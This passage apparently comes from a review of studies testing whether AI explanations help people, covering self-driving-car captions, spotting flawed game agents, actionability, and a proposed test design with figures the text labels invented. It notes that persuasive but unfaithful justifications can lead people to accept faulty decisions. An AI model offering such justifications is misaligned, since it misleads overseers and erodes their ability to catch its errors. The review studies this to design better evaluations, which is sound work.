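Other studies have found a similar gap. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), altered images of a game helped people understand different agents' strategies, but left them dissatisfied and did not help them choose a suitable agent for a particular task. The planning study by Fouilhé and colleagues found the opposite, with better ratings but no significant gain in scores.

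### Who broke the rules of the road

*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) tested whether explanations help people judge who is at fault in traffic. The study showed 24 traffic situations to 101 people in the UK. Each situation was a sequence of still pictures, with a caption presented as coming from a self-driving car. The cars drove on the right and the road signs were invented, so that everyone had to learn the rules from the pictures and captions.

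Four groups of participants each read a different type of caption about a car's actions. "What" captions only described what the car was doing, "why" captions gave the reason for it, "why not" captions gave the reason the car didn't do something else, and "what if" captions described the result of another action. Participants then took a 30-question quiz without captions, in which they identified who had broken a rule, predicted the car's next action and picked the best description of a scene.

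| Type of caption | Average quiz score (out of 30) | Average rating of the explanations (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |

The "why not" group did significantly better than every other group at identifying who had broken a rule and at predicting the car's next action. But people rated the "why" captions highest. The type of caption mattered most in scenes with a collision or an emergency vehicle.

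Omeiza presents this as evidence for contrastive explanations, but the captions also differed in content. For collisions and near misses, "why not" captions had to state the relevant traffic rule emphatically, while "why" captions only had to mention how someone had broken it. People who had read the rules in full would be better at spotting violations, whatever form the explanation took. Winikoff's contrastive answers were shorter than the full ones because they left information out, whereas Omeiza's "why not" captions often added some, so the two studies support each other less than the shared word "contrastive" suggests.

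Trust in self-driving cars mostly fell during the study, and changes in trust were unrelated to quiz scores. The decline may have been reasonable, since participants saw the car fail to avoid several collisions that other drivers caused. One participant wrote that the car mostly followed the rules but should have been better at avoiding crashes. The study can't show whether trust fell by the right amount, because it had no standard for how much trust the car deserved.

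### Catching an agent's mistakes

A more direct test is to show people an agent that has gone wrong and ask them to find the fault. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a test in which people who weren't experts in machine learning watched two agents play the video game *Space Invaders*, with and without explanations, and had to say which agent was flawed. An explanation that made both agents look competent would not help participants answer correctly.

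Finding the specific mistake is harder. *ACTER* (2024) presents a method for finding earlier changes to an agent's actions that would have prevented a failure. Sixty people studied its explanations of crashes. One group learned which action to change and what the agent should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Both groups then saw crashes without explanations and had to work out how to prevent them. The extra detail didn't help people diagnose or correct the failures. *ACTER* notes that the task required reasoning about long chains of events. Because both groups received explanations, the study doesn't show whether an explanation is better than none.

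Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, propose judging an explanation by what people do with it. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI systems that recommended drug doses or school courses. They used the interviews to list 60 actions people might take, such as calling a pharmacist, and 12 kinds of information that would support those actions. Developers could use the list to specify what an explanation should enable people to do, then check whether people do it.

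This would make it easier to test a claim that an explanation is "useful". The delivery robot's engineers might predict that its answer about the glassware will lead the supervisor to tell it about a padded crate. However, some actions on the list are changes of belief, such as one doctor's example of trusting the system more. A persuasive but false explanation could increase trust too, so the test also has to establish whether the action was right.

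### Separating useful from persuasive

*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) calls an argument that a decision is correct a "justification", which need not include any information about how the system reached the decision. A good test has to distinguish a justification from a faithful explanation, and a trust questionnaire can't do this if every decision in the test is sound.

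The test therefore needs a mixture of sound and faulty decisions, which the researchers have classified beforehand. Suppose people act as the robot's supervisor and decide whether to accept each of its choices. One group receives no explanations and another receives faithful ones from the robot's decision record. A third receives persuasive justifications from a writer who knows what the robot chose but not why. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

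| Explanation | Sound decisions accepted | Faulty decisions accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Persuasive justification | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Faithful explanation | 80% | 20% | 60 |

The persuasive justification is worse than no explanation when people judge both sound and unsound decisions, because it makes them accept almost everything. It would have looked best if the researchers had included only sound decisions. The difference between the acceptance rates for sound and unsound decisions directly measures appropriate trust. Chakraborti and colleagues asked people for a similar judgement about routes in their study of model reconciliation.

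Participants also need a way to recognise a fault. Even a faithful answer from the robot about the glassware would reveal an unnecessary detour only to someone who knew about the padded crate. The faithful and persuasive answers should be about the same length and equally easy to read, since Winikoff's results suggest that length alone may reduce trust.

Even this test would miss a sound decision made for a bad reason. For example, a robot carrying glassware might be right to take the lake path, but have chosen it because it came first in a list. To detect this, the researchers would have to add a prediction test. They could ask people which route the robot will take when the list is reordered, then run the robot to check.
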